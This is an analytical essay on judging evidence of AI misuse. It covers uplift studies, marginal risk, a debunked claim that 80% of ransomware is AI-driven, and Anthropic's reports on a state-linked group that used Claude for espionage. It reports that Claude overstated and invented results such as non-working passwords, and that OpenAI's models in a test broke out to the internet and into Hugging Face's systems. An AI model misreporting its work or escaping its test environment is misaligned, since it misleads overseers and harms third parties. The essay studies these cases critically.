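# Exposure, Capability and Realized Harm in Evidence about AI Misuse

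## From what a model can do to who is harmed

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Fraudsters use chatbots to write scam messages, hackers use them to write and fix malicious code, propagandists generate articles and video, and governments worry that someone will eventually use a model to help make a biological weapon. Most of these systems are general-purpose, built for office work, programming and study, so the same request can come from a criminal or a student. Researchers have worried about malicious uses for decades, but they became an everyday political issue only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then governments have founded institutes to test models, and AI companies have written policies that tie their safeguards to what a model can do in tests.

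Accurate reports about AI misuse can differ a good deal in how close they come to showing that someone was harmed. For example, a laboratory may announce that a model passed a test of hacking skill, a security firm may count attacks, and a newspaper may describe a theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from over 100 experts, found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. They left open whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish.

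### Six steps and a forged invoice

Suppose a homeowner owes a kitchen fitter $5,000, and a fraudster wants the money. Capability means that a chatbot, given a few of the fitter's old emails, can write a convincing message announcing new bank details. Access means that this fraudster can get a model to do it, either because a company's safeguards let the request through or because anyone can download the model and run it at home. Attempted misuse begins when the fraudster generates the message and sends it. The attempt succeeds if the homeowner pays into the wrong account. Realized harm is the money the homeowner ends up losing, which may be less than $5,000, since the bank can sometimes recall a payment.

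Attributable harm is the part of that loss that would not have happened without the chatbot. It is zero if the fraudster had an old template that would have worked just as well, but it may be the whole loss if the fraudster could not have written a plausible sentence in the homeowner's language without it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar chain: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is a criminal who automates spear phishing (deceptive emails tailored to particular targets) to get into a company's systems. The initial harm is the break-in. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's files to a foreign state that copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result. The chain is meant to identify points where society can step in, for example by training staff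 to spot the email or planting false documents on the server. A claim that AI caused the deaths would also need a step for attribution. The chain has none, and its purpose doesn't require one, because trained staff protect a company whoever or whatever wrote the email.

How much a capability matters also depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. In invoice fraud, a chatbot adds one rung for a gang that already has a hacked mailbox, a list of unpaid bills and accounts for moving stolen money, while a teenager with only the chatbot still lacks most of the other rungs. Similarly, a model can write large amounts of propaganda but can't supply an audience for it. In biology, CSIS contrasts a study in which AI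 raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol 4.7-fold with a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect on finishing the practical work.

Many claims about misuse are about exposure, which is distinct from both capability and harm. The word has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean contact, as when a person has seen a fake video or opened a forged invoice. It can also mean vulnerability, as when a server has an unpatched flaw or a firm lets its suppliers change their bank details by email. Contact happens only after an attempt, while a vulnerability can exist for years without one. Neither kind of exposure can be counted to find the number of victims, and the count of vulnerable systems can even rise because defenders have found old flaws before attackers did.

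### What each kind of evidence observes

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the study of misuse into plausibility (whether a system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it does it) and observed use (whether people use it that way). A tester who gets a model to produce one good forged invoice has shown plausibility. A fraudster cares about performance, which includes price, reliability and effort, and will keep using an old template if it does the job. Observed use can differ from what analysts expect. Goldstein and Sastry recall that American analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help Soviet spies break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals hiding their own traffic.

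The public learns about observed use mostly through incident reports, which are records of particular events that a database, a company or an authority has linked to AI. Such a report directly captures an event or a trace of one, such as a payment, a suspended account or a log of prompts. An AI company can see what a user asked for but often can't see what the user did next. Victims see the damage but may never learn which tools the attacker used. Because attackers hide, the cases that come to light are not a fair sample of all cases. People and institutions also hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, according to Bengio and colleagues.

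An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people with and without AI access perform a task set by researchers. If the researchers assign people to the two groups at random and keep the groups apart, the study can show that AI caused the difference in performance. Applying the result to real attackers takes judgement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and have to decide which traits of a terrorist their volunteers should share. Researchers also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: RAND, an American research organisation, means any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI safety institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has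 used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. Here, uplift means how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the tools otherwise available.

A threat assessment is an expert or official judgement of what adversaries are doing or will probably do. Readers get the assessor's inference from evidence that may combine secret intelligence, incident reports and test scores. In their review of cybercrime trends, for example, Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the recent rise in phishing. Their reasons were that phishing is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources describe criminals using AI for it. They thought AI's part in the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes. Both judgements are reasonable, but neither rests on a measurement of how much phishing or theft there would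 have been without AI.

### Attempts, success and loss

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for comparing the danger limits that AI companies set themselves, takes expected harm as its basic quantity for misuse and separates the harm that would occur anyway from the harm that AI adds. In its simplest form the quantity is a product:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × loss per success

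Write N for attempts, p for the probability of success and L for the loss, with a subscript 1 for the world with AI and 0 for the world without it. Then

AI's effect = (N₁ × p₁ × L₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × L₀)

A test of a model gives evidence about p, and often about only part of p. The invented figures below, for a gang that forges invoices, show how little that evidence can establish about harm.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Victims | Expected harm |
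|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | $5,000 | 20 | $100,000 |
| Better emails, fewer sent | 510 | 4% | $5,000 | about 20 | $102,000 |
| Better emails, smaller payments | 1,000 | 4% | $2,550 | 40 | $102,000 |
| Same emails, many more sent | 5,000 | 2% | $5,000 | 100 | $500,000 |

In the second and third rows the tool doubles the success rate, but the total loss rises by only 2 per cent. In one case each tailored email takes so long to prepare that the gang sends about half as many. In the other the better emails win over warier customers, who pay only a deposit. The number of victims doubles in that case, so the result also depends on whether harm is measured by victims or by money lost. In the last row the tool doesn't change the success rate, so a test of email quality would find no uplift. Harm is still five times as high, because emails take much less effort to write and the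 gang sends more of them.

The product without AI is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the system, and it may differ from last year's figure. Suppose that in the year the gang adopts its better emails, banks begin holding large payments to new accounts, and the average loss falls to $2,500 whether or not AI wrote the email. The gang makes 1,000 attempts, succeeds in 4 per cent of them and takes $100,000, the same total as the year before. Comparing the two years suggests that AI made no difference. But under the new bank rule the old emails would have brought in only $50,000, so half of the realized harm is attributable to AI. When something other than AI pushes losses up, the same comparison can just as easily overstate AI's effect.

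*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) did not find the jump in phishing that many people expected after ChatGPT appeared. The FBI's complaint centre detected no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing emails was probably not what had limited phishers, though they allowed that criminals might just be slow to adopt the tools. The Freenom drop supports their view of what limits phishing, but it also makes the industry group's figures a poor test of AI's effect, since it could have hidden a small increase due to chatbots. The figures are also old. A source quoted by Bengio and colleagues reported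 that identity-based attacks, which target people's accounts and logins, rose by 32 per cent in the first half of 2025.

The other missing number is usually the denominator, the total from which the counted cases come. Three hundred AI-written invoices would be three quarters of the forgeries if investigators had found 400 in all, but less than 0.1 per cent if they had found 400,000. A success rate also needs a denominator, and for most crimes nobody has it, because failed attempts leave few records. Surveys can sometimes provide one. In a study of over 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That figure depends on what people knew and were willing to say, but it is a rate of realized harm, which a list of news stories cannot provide.

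Analysts who want a total need a value for every factor they multiply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI from base rates (how often such events have happened in the past), then estimating how much AI adds. It recommends using experts' estimates where records are insufficient.

### Marginal risk

The demand for a baseline took hold in this field during a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Critics warned that criminals could remove the safeguards and that the developer could never recall the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right quantity was marginal risk, which is how much an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or with older technology such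 as web search. Bommasani and Kapoor had urged the same approach in an earlier policy brief, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* turned it into a procedure.

The procedure has six parts. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; presents evidence of what the model adds; assesses how easily defenders could respond; and states the assumptions. For forged invoices, this would mean counting the forgeries that predate chatbots and describing the checks banks already use to stop some of them, before assessing how well a model writes. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded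 that those studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not call the studies wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different judgments when they applied the framework to different kinds of misuse, which makes it less suspect than if it had always led to "low". They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open image models let people with no skill produce pictures of a specific person, some of the models ran on a phone, and there were already identifiable victims.

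The low rating dates from February 2024 and should be cited with that date. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security test had exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The episode does not reverse the rating by itself, because no criminal was involved and the models were not open, but anyone relying on the rating has to redo the analysis.

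There is also disagreement about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, with a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The argument for the second baseline is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten successive models adds 5 per cent to the risk left by its predecessor, each looks nearly harmless, yet the total risk ends up 63 per cent higher. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, adds a practical objection to policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with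 weaker ones. The company can rarely be sure how capable the rival's model is or how weak its safeguards are.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, carry the comparison down from society to the single user. They want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their design has three conditions. In one, people work with web search and other ordinary tools; in another, the model works alone; in the last, people work with the model. The model-alone condition is there to reveal whether the human contributed anything or merely passed on the machine's answer. The main result is a ratio,

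U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

so that 1 means no uplift and 5 a fivefold improvement. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability. The published studies they reviewed, most of them on biological or chemical weapons, gave ratios from 0.94 to 2.5 where there was a ratio to report, often from very small groups.

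This is a clear advance on asking whether a model ever produces dangerous text. For the invoice gang, though, U is at best an estimate of p₁ ÷ p₀ on a safe stand-in for the real task. It leaves out attempts and losses, so the gang that sends five times as many emails has a U of exactly 1. U also doesn't show the absolute size of a change, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent gives the same U as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that marginal risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in fatal shark attacks. An infinite U needs particular care in small trials, because even if 5 per cent of unaided people could do a task, a control group of eight would contain no successes about two times in three.

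Researchers also disagree about how much proof to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, to guard against reporting effects that don't exist. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional 0.05 and ask for studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of meaningful size. They also argue for lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their approach seems right for deciding whether to add a safeguard, but telling the public that AI has already made people more dangerous requires a stricter standard.

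### How claims slip

Most overstatements about AI misuse, and many understatements, come from skipping one of these steps without acknowledging it. The most common mistake is to treat evidence that a model can do something as evidence that it does so in practice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain that many papers present success on hacking exercises as direct evidence of risk, when the exercises measure capability and don't show whether attackers will adopt the tool or gain much from it.

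It is a mistake to count everyone reached as persuaded or harmed. A million views of a fake video represent at most a million people, fewer if some watched it twice, and some of those viewers did not take it seriously. Counting every unpatched server as a victim is the same mistake.

One error is to treat harm that involved AI as harm caused by AI. If a fraudster has a chatbot correct the spelling in an old template, a tally of AI-enabled fraud may include the case, even though the victim might have lost the money without the chatbot.

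An increase in reports can be mistaken for an increase in harm. If the police record 100 cases one year and 200 the next, while the share of victims who come forward rises from 5 to 10 per cent, there were 2,000 victims in both years. Bengio and colleagues raise the same doubt about cyberattacks, where a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI assistance or better detection.

The last mistake runs in the opposite direction, treating an absence of recorded harm as an absence of risk. A long period without reports is good evidence of low risk for a frequent crime that people readily report, but weak evidence for a rare catastrophe. An event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has a 94 per cent chance of not happening in three years. If it would kill thousands of people, its expected harm is large throughout that period.

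## The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks were driven by AI

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files or locks their systems so that the attacker can demand money to restore access. A recorded attack usually has an identifiable victim, so claims about AI and ransomware are more directly tied to realized harm than most claims about AI misuse. Supporting them requires evidence that AI played a part in the attack and of how large that part was.

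*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, states in its executive summary that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". It describes the work as data-driven research on 2,800 attacks. Siegel and Zeijlemaker belong to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research group at the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

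### Eight groups, 2,272 attacks

The exact figure was 80.83 per cent, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. Siegel and colleagues got the 2,272 by adding up the attacks of eight criminal groups that they labelled "AI-enabled":

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
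| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security firm's account of detecting one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Notice of an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security firm's report on the group's use of AI |

Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a labelled group as an AI attack. They don't describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI, and they don't name the database their counts came from. If LockBit's members had used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note, this method would still have added 815 attacks to the AI total. If all eight labels were correct and each group used AI in exactly one attack, the true share would be 8 in 2,811, or 0.3 per cent, but the method would still give 80.83 per cent.

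Siegel and colleagues call the denominator, 2,811, the total of recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the number of attacks that their last table lists for ten groups in 2024: the eight above, plus Play with 340 and Medusa with 199. Attacks by all other groups are missing. Clop's attacks are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, although the paper presents Clop as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware. The table's heading also describes the ten as the top "AI-associated" groups, and on that description the share should have been 100 per cent. The 80.83 per cent figure is eight groups' share of the attacks listed for ten.

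In the same table, the eight groups account for 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks in 2023, or 82.2 per cent. By the paper's own method, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly in 2024, although Siegel and colleagues saw a surge of AI-driven attacks that year.

### What the labels rest on

Four of the labels cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. CISA writes these advisories to help defenders recognise a group. CISA (2024) said its advisory on RansomHub contained signs of compromise, attackers' techniques and detection methods, drawn from FBI investigations and other reporting. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who works on ransomware incidents, objected that the advisories never mention AI.

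The other citations are weak for different reasons. A forecast that Akira would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025 cannot show that any of its 314 attacks in 2024 used AI. The pages on Cactus and DragonForce each describe one incident, so they could at most support a claim about that incident. Only FunkSec has a source that is plainly about attackers using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion article that rejects the 80 per cent figure, accepts that FunkSec probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6 per cent.

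Even a well-supported label for a ransomware group would be weak evidence about any particular attack. In most large ransomware operations, a core group writes the software and rents it to outsiders, known as affiliates, who break into the victims' networks. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, a CISA advisory on LockBit, reports that the operation's attacks vary significantly in their methods because it has so many unconnected affiliates. Affiliates also move between groups, and RansomHub had recently attracted some from LockBit. An investigator who found that one LockBit affiliate used a chatbot to write phishing emails would learn almost nothing about how another affiliate works.

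A group's use of AI is better evidence about its attacks when AI helped build the software those attacks share. If a group's programmers used a chatbot to write its encryption software, as FunkSec's may have, every attack with that software involves some AI-assisted code. But this wouldn't show that AI drove those attacks, or that the victims would have escaped without it. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the leading groups develop their code in-house and were already good at it, so a chatbot may have saved them some time without changing the outcome for victims.

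Siegel and colleagues also use "AI" loosely. They list WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 by copying themselves from machine to machine, as examples of AI-powered attacks. They say LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to pick the best moment to encrypt files, often at night or on a holiday, although a timer could do that. They describe Emotet, which guesses weak passwords and scans networks for badly configured machines, as having "AI-like" features. If ordinary automation counts as AI, so does most malicious software of the past few decades, and the percentage doesn't show how much criminals have gained from recent models.

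### From "utilizing AI" to "made possible"

In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues wrote that 80.83 per cent of attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Read literally, this describes who carried out the attacks, but the title and executive summary make the stronger claim that AI drove them. The MIT group repeated that stronger claim. Stuart Madnick, the group's co-director, told a members' conference in May 2025 that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the summary in MIT CAMS's *AI and Cybersecurity*. In MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025), the group wrote that researchers "were able to determine" that AI now powered 80 per cent of attacks.

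Zach Church, an editor at MIT Sloan, then wrote a blog post about the paper. MIT later changed the text, but the blogger Notaspampeanas had reposted the original in *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*. Church originally wrote that the researchers had examined 2,800 attacks and found that 80 per cent "were powered by artificial intelligence". A reader would naturally assume that someone had investigated each attack.

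Journalists went further. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told readers of the trade site SecureWorld that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive, real-world data. TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires someone to have ruled out AI in the other 539 attacks, and all anyone knew about those was that Play or Medusa had carried them out. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*, an article for investors, said the attacks were "made possible with the help of artificial intelligence". This implies that four fifths of the world's recent ransomware attacks would not have happened without AI. Siegel and colleagues had not studied what would have happened without AI, and the sentence in the body of their paper makes no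 such claim.

### Criticism and withdrawal

The paper circulated for about six months before Beaumont publicly criticized it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported in November 2025 that Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and complained that it described almost every major ransomware group, without evidence, as using AI. Beaumont monitors many of these groups and said the description was false. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, wrote that the paper in effect counted an attack as having "used AI" if the attackers were known to use AI for anything at all, and that it never explained how even that was known. Hutchins had tracked many of the groups in his job and was sure they did not use AI. He added that several of the groups cited had died out before 2023.

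The complaint about method is decisive, and anyone can confirm it by adding eight numbers. The complaint about defunct groups is fair but matters less to the percentage, because all eight groups in the sum have recorded attacks in 2024. Older names such as Maze and Emotet appear instead among the paper's examples of what AI-powered ransomware can do. The critics' statements that particular groups did not use AI are also hard to prove. An analyst who follows a gang may see its software, servers and sometimes internal messages, but would probably not see a member asking a chatbot for help at home. Even so, the burden of proof was on the people who published the percentage, which they gave to two decimal places.

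There was also an alleged conflict of interest. According to Techzine, a technology news site, two MIT professors sit on Safe Security's board and the company funds the collaboration. The paper's title page identifies two authors as Safe Security employees, but the paper does not disclose the board seats or the funding. When it recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, it cites an article on Safe Security's website about how the company is transforming that field. These ties do not make the figure wrong, but they give readers a reason to check it because it favours the sponsor's market. The figure does not hold up when checked.

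MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a notice that it was being updated in light of recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He summed up the paper's main points: ransomware attackers are increasingly using AI, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can already take steps to prepare. This position is much more modest than the published one. It is also hard to reconcile with the newsletter's claim that AI powers 80 per cent of attacks, since nobody could have determined that figure without a way to measure AI's use.

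No revised version seems to have appeared. Church's blog post is still online under a new title, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. An editor's note, still there in May 2026, says that references to the working paper have been removed while it is updated. MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of that year, does not mention the paper or its withdrawal. As Pixel Envy noted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, the same TechRadar journalist reported both the claim and its collapse, but did not correct the earlier article or mention it in the later one.

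### Counting attack by attack

A real estimate of AI's share would start with a random sample of attacks rather than a list of groups. Investigators would define AI use in advance and distinguish a chatbot that corrected the grammar of a ransom note from a model that chose which machines to attack. They would then search the records of each case for evidence such as prompts left on a seized server, malicious code that contacts a model while it runs, or an AI company's match between a banned account and a known victim.

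Many cases would remain undecided, and an honest result would include them. Suppose investigators sample 200 attacks and find traces of AI in 10, good records without any trace in 60, and records too poor to judge in the other 130. The share of attacks with detectable AI use then lies between 5 and 70 per cent. Even good records can miss some uses, since an email written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a careful person. To attribute harm to AI, the investigators would also have to ask whether each attack would have failed, or done less damage, without it.

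Nobody has published a count of this kind for ransomware, but companies that respond to incidents do record how attackers get in. Pixel Envy quotes Beaumont, who summarizes these companies' reports as showing that attackers mostly misuse stolen passwords or exploit unpatched devices at the edge of a network. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, Gooding's post for the security firm Socket, draws on Verizon's widely used annual report on data breaches and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Gooding read these sources as showing that attackers were experimenting with AI tools, but that most ransomware attacks were not AI-driven and long-established weaknesses were still the main way in.

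These findings are strong evidence against the 80 per cent figure, but they can't show that AI was absent. An attacker recorded as breaking in with a stolen password may still have asked a chatbot to sort the stolen files afterwards. The records are better evidence about whether attackers needed AI. Most break-ins relied on methods that worked before chatbots existed, which suggests that many of the attacks would have happened anyway. Beaumont's further statement that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" goes too far, given FunkSec. In August 2025, researchers also discovered PromptLock, a program that uses a local OpenAI model to write malicious scripts as it runs, though its discovery doesn't show that anyone used it on a victim.

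*Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives an economic reason to expect criminals to adopt AI slowly. Most cybercriminals follow others rather than innovate, and they have little to gain from risking time on a new method while the old one still makes money. Past changes in ransomware came largely from new business strategies. The argument explains well why established groups would be slow to start, but it also implies that adoption could be quick once a few criminals had visibly profited from AI, because others would copy them.

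By 2026 there was more evidence of AI use in ransomware attacks. *AI and Ransomware*, published by the security company Black Kite, describes JADEPUFFER, an operation that Sysdig researchers identified, as an early case of AI supporting the technical execution of an attack. It also describes a group called TITAN AI Team, which advertises AI-driven analysis of stolen data as one of its main strengths. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate this ability, because victims may pay sooner if they believe a machine has read every stolen file. A researcher who classified groups by their own claims would repeat the 2025 mistake, with a source that looks more credible, by counting all of TITAN's attacks as AI attacks.

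## Anthropic's reports on attackers who used Claude

Siegel and colleagues labelled ransomware groups "AI-enabled" without having seen any of them use AI. A company that runs an AI model has better evidence, because it can examine records of its users' requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several reports based on such records. These reports are among the most direct public evidence of attempted misuse.

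Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaves a fuller record than an ordinary chatbot because the model runs commands itself and receives the results, which sometimes include a victim's data. But attackers may also plan offline, use other companies' models or sell stolen data months later, and none of that appears in Anthropic's records.

### About thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers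 and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the attackers obtained passwords and private data.

If a handful means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 per cent of its thirty targets. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that the model's unreliability might explain the low success rate. Anthropic had found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. But the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often spies get into similar organisations by other means, and an intelligence agency might consider four break-ins out of thirty a very good result.

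Some news coverage did not distinguish the organizations the attackers targeted from those they breached. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens with the claim that the group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations".

### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of it. Anthropic gave this figure in its full report and in a shorter announcement with the same title. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, repeated it to Congress in December 2025, as recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The figure did not measure the same thing in all three.

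| Where the figure appeared | What AI did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report, summary | "tactical operations" |
| Full report, main text | "all tactical work", with humans supplying 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
| Announcement | "the campaign" |
| Graham's written testimony | the campaign's "tasks" |
| Graham's spoken testimony | work "that previously required humans" |

The human operators chose the targets and decided whether to go ahead. Tactical work excludes those decisions, though "the campaign" would normally include them. Graham's spoken version is a counterfactual claim because it depends on how much labour a human team would have needed for the same operation.

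Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. These measures reflect the amount of model activity, so they go up even when a model repeats a failed step and the attackers get no closer to the data.

The operators' share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example are paired, and likewise the longer ones, the operators contributed only 3 to 5 per cent of the combined time. But measured by important decisions, they did nearly everything, since Anthropic estimated that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

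The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the system that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. For example, if Claude did work that would have taken people 900 hours, and the operators spent 100 hours supervising it, AI did 90 per cent of the work. If building the system took another 400 hours, AI's share falls to 64 per cent.

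Graham and Klein both estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. This is more useful than the percentage because it at least gives a comparison with an operation that did not use AI. But Graham called the estimate preliminary, and the two figures may be the same rough judgement in different forms. If AI did the work of ten people under one human manager, its share would be ten elevenths, or 91 per cent. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which originally said the model made thousands of requests per second at its peak. The next day, the company changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

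Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI did, we would not know how much of the harm was due to AI. That depends on whether the group would otherwise have assigned ten people to these targets.

### The critics and the later evidence

Security researchers complained most about the absence of indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray pointed out that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a researcher known as djnn, who said that little in the report was verifiable and that it "smells like bullshit". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

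Others doubted that AI had added much. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the ransomware paper, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said nobody yet knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

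The complaint about indicators is fair, and it means that outsiders had to take the report largely on trust, but it is not evidence that the break-ins did not happen. Easterly's question matters most for judging harm, because it is about what would have happened without AI. Anthropic partly conceded Beaumont's point. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. LeCun questioned Anthropic's motive. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, but so did LeCun's employer, Meta, which had released open models.

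Later evidence has weakened Tentler's doubt the most. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the test in which its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it is no longer plausible that models can't do this kind of work. Anthropic has since described several other groups that used Claude in similar ways. In September 2026 it published indicators for some of them, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy.

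MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, now has an entry on the GTG-1002 campaign. The entry does not independently confirm the campaign's details, because every technique in it is sourced to the same single reference. Anthropic's report, Graham's testimony and the ATT&CK entry therefore amount to one source for those details.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security firm Volexity, which included technical indicators for a group that Volexity believed was using language models. Working from the victim's side, Volexity could examine the attacks but had to infer the use of AI from oddities such as nonsensical decisions, and it warned that no single clue could prove it. The strongest evidence would match an AI company's records with a victim's, because Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude but not the whole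 attack. Nobody has published such a match for GTG-1002.

### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, matched the summaries to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

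An attacker entered this sample only if they used Claude, Anthropic's automated systems or investigators noticed them, Anthropic banned their account, and the account left enough detail for the researchers to identify their techniques. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, so the study also leaves out banned users who made only a few vague requests.

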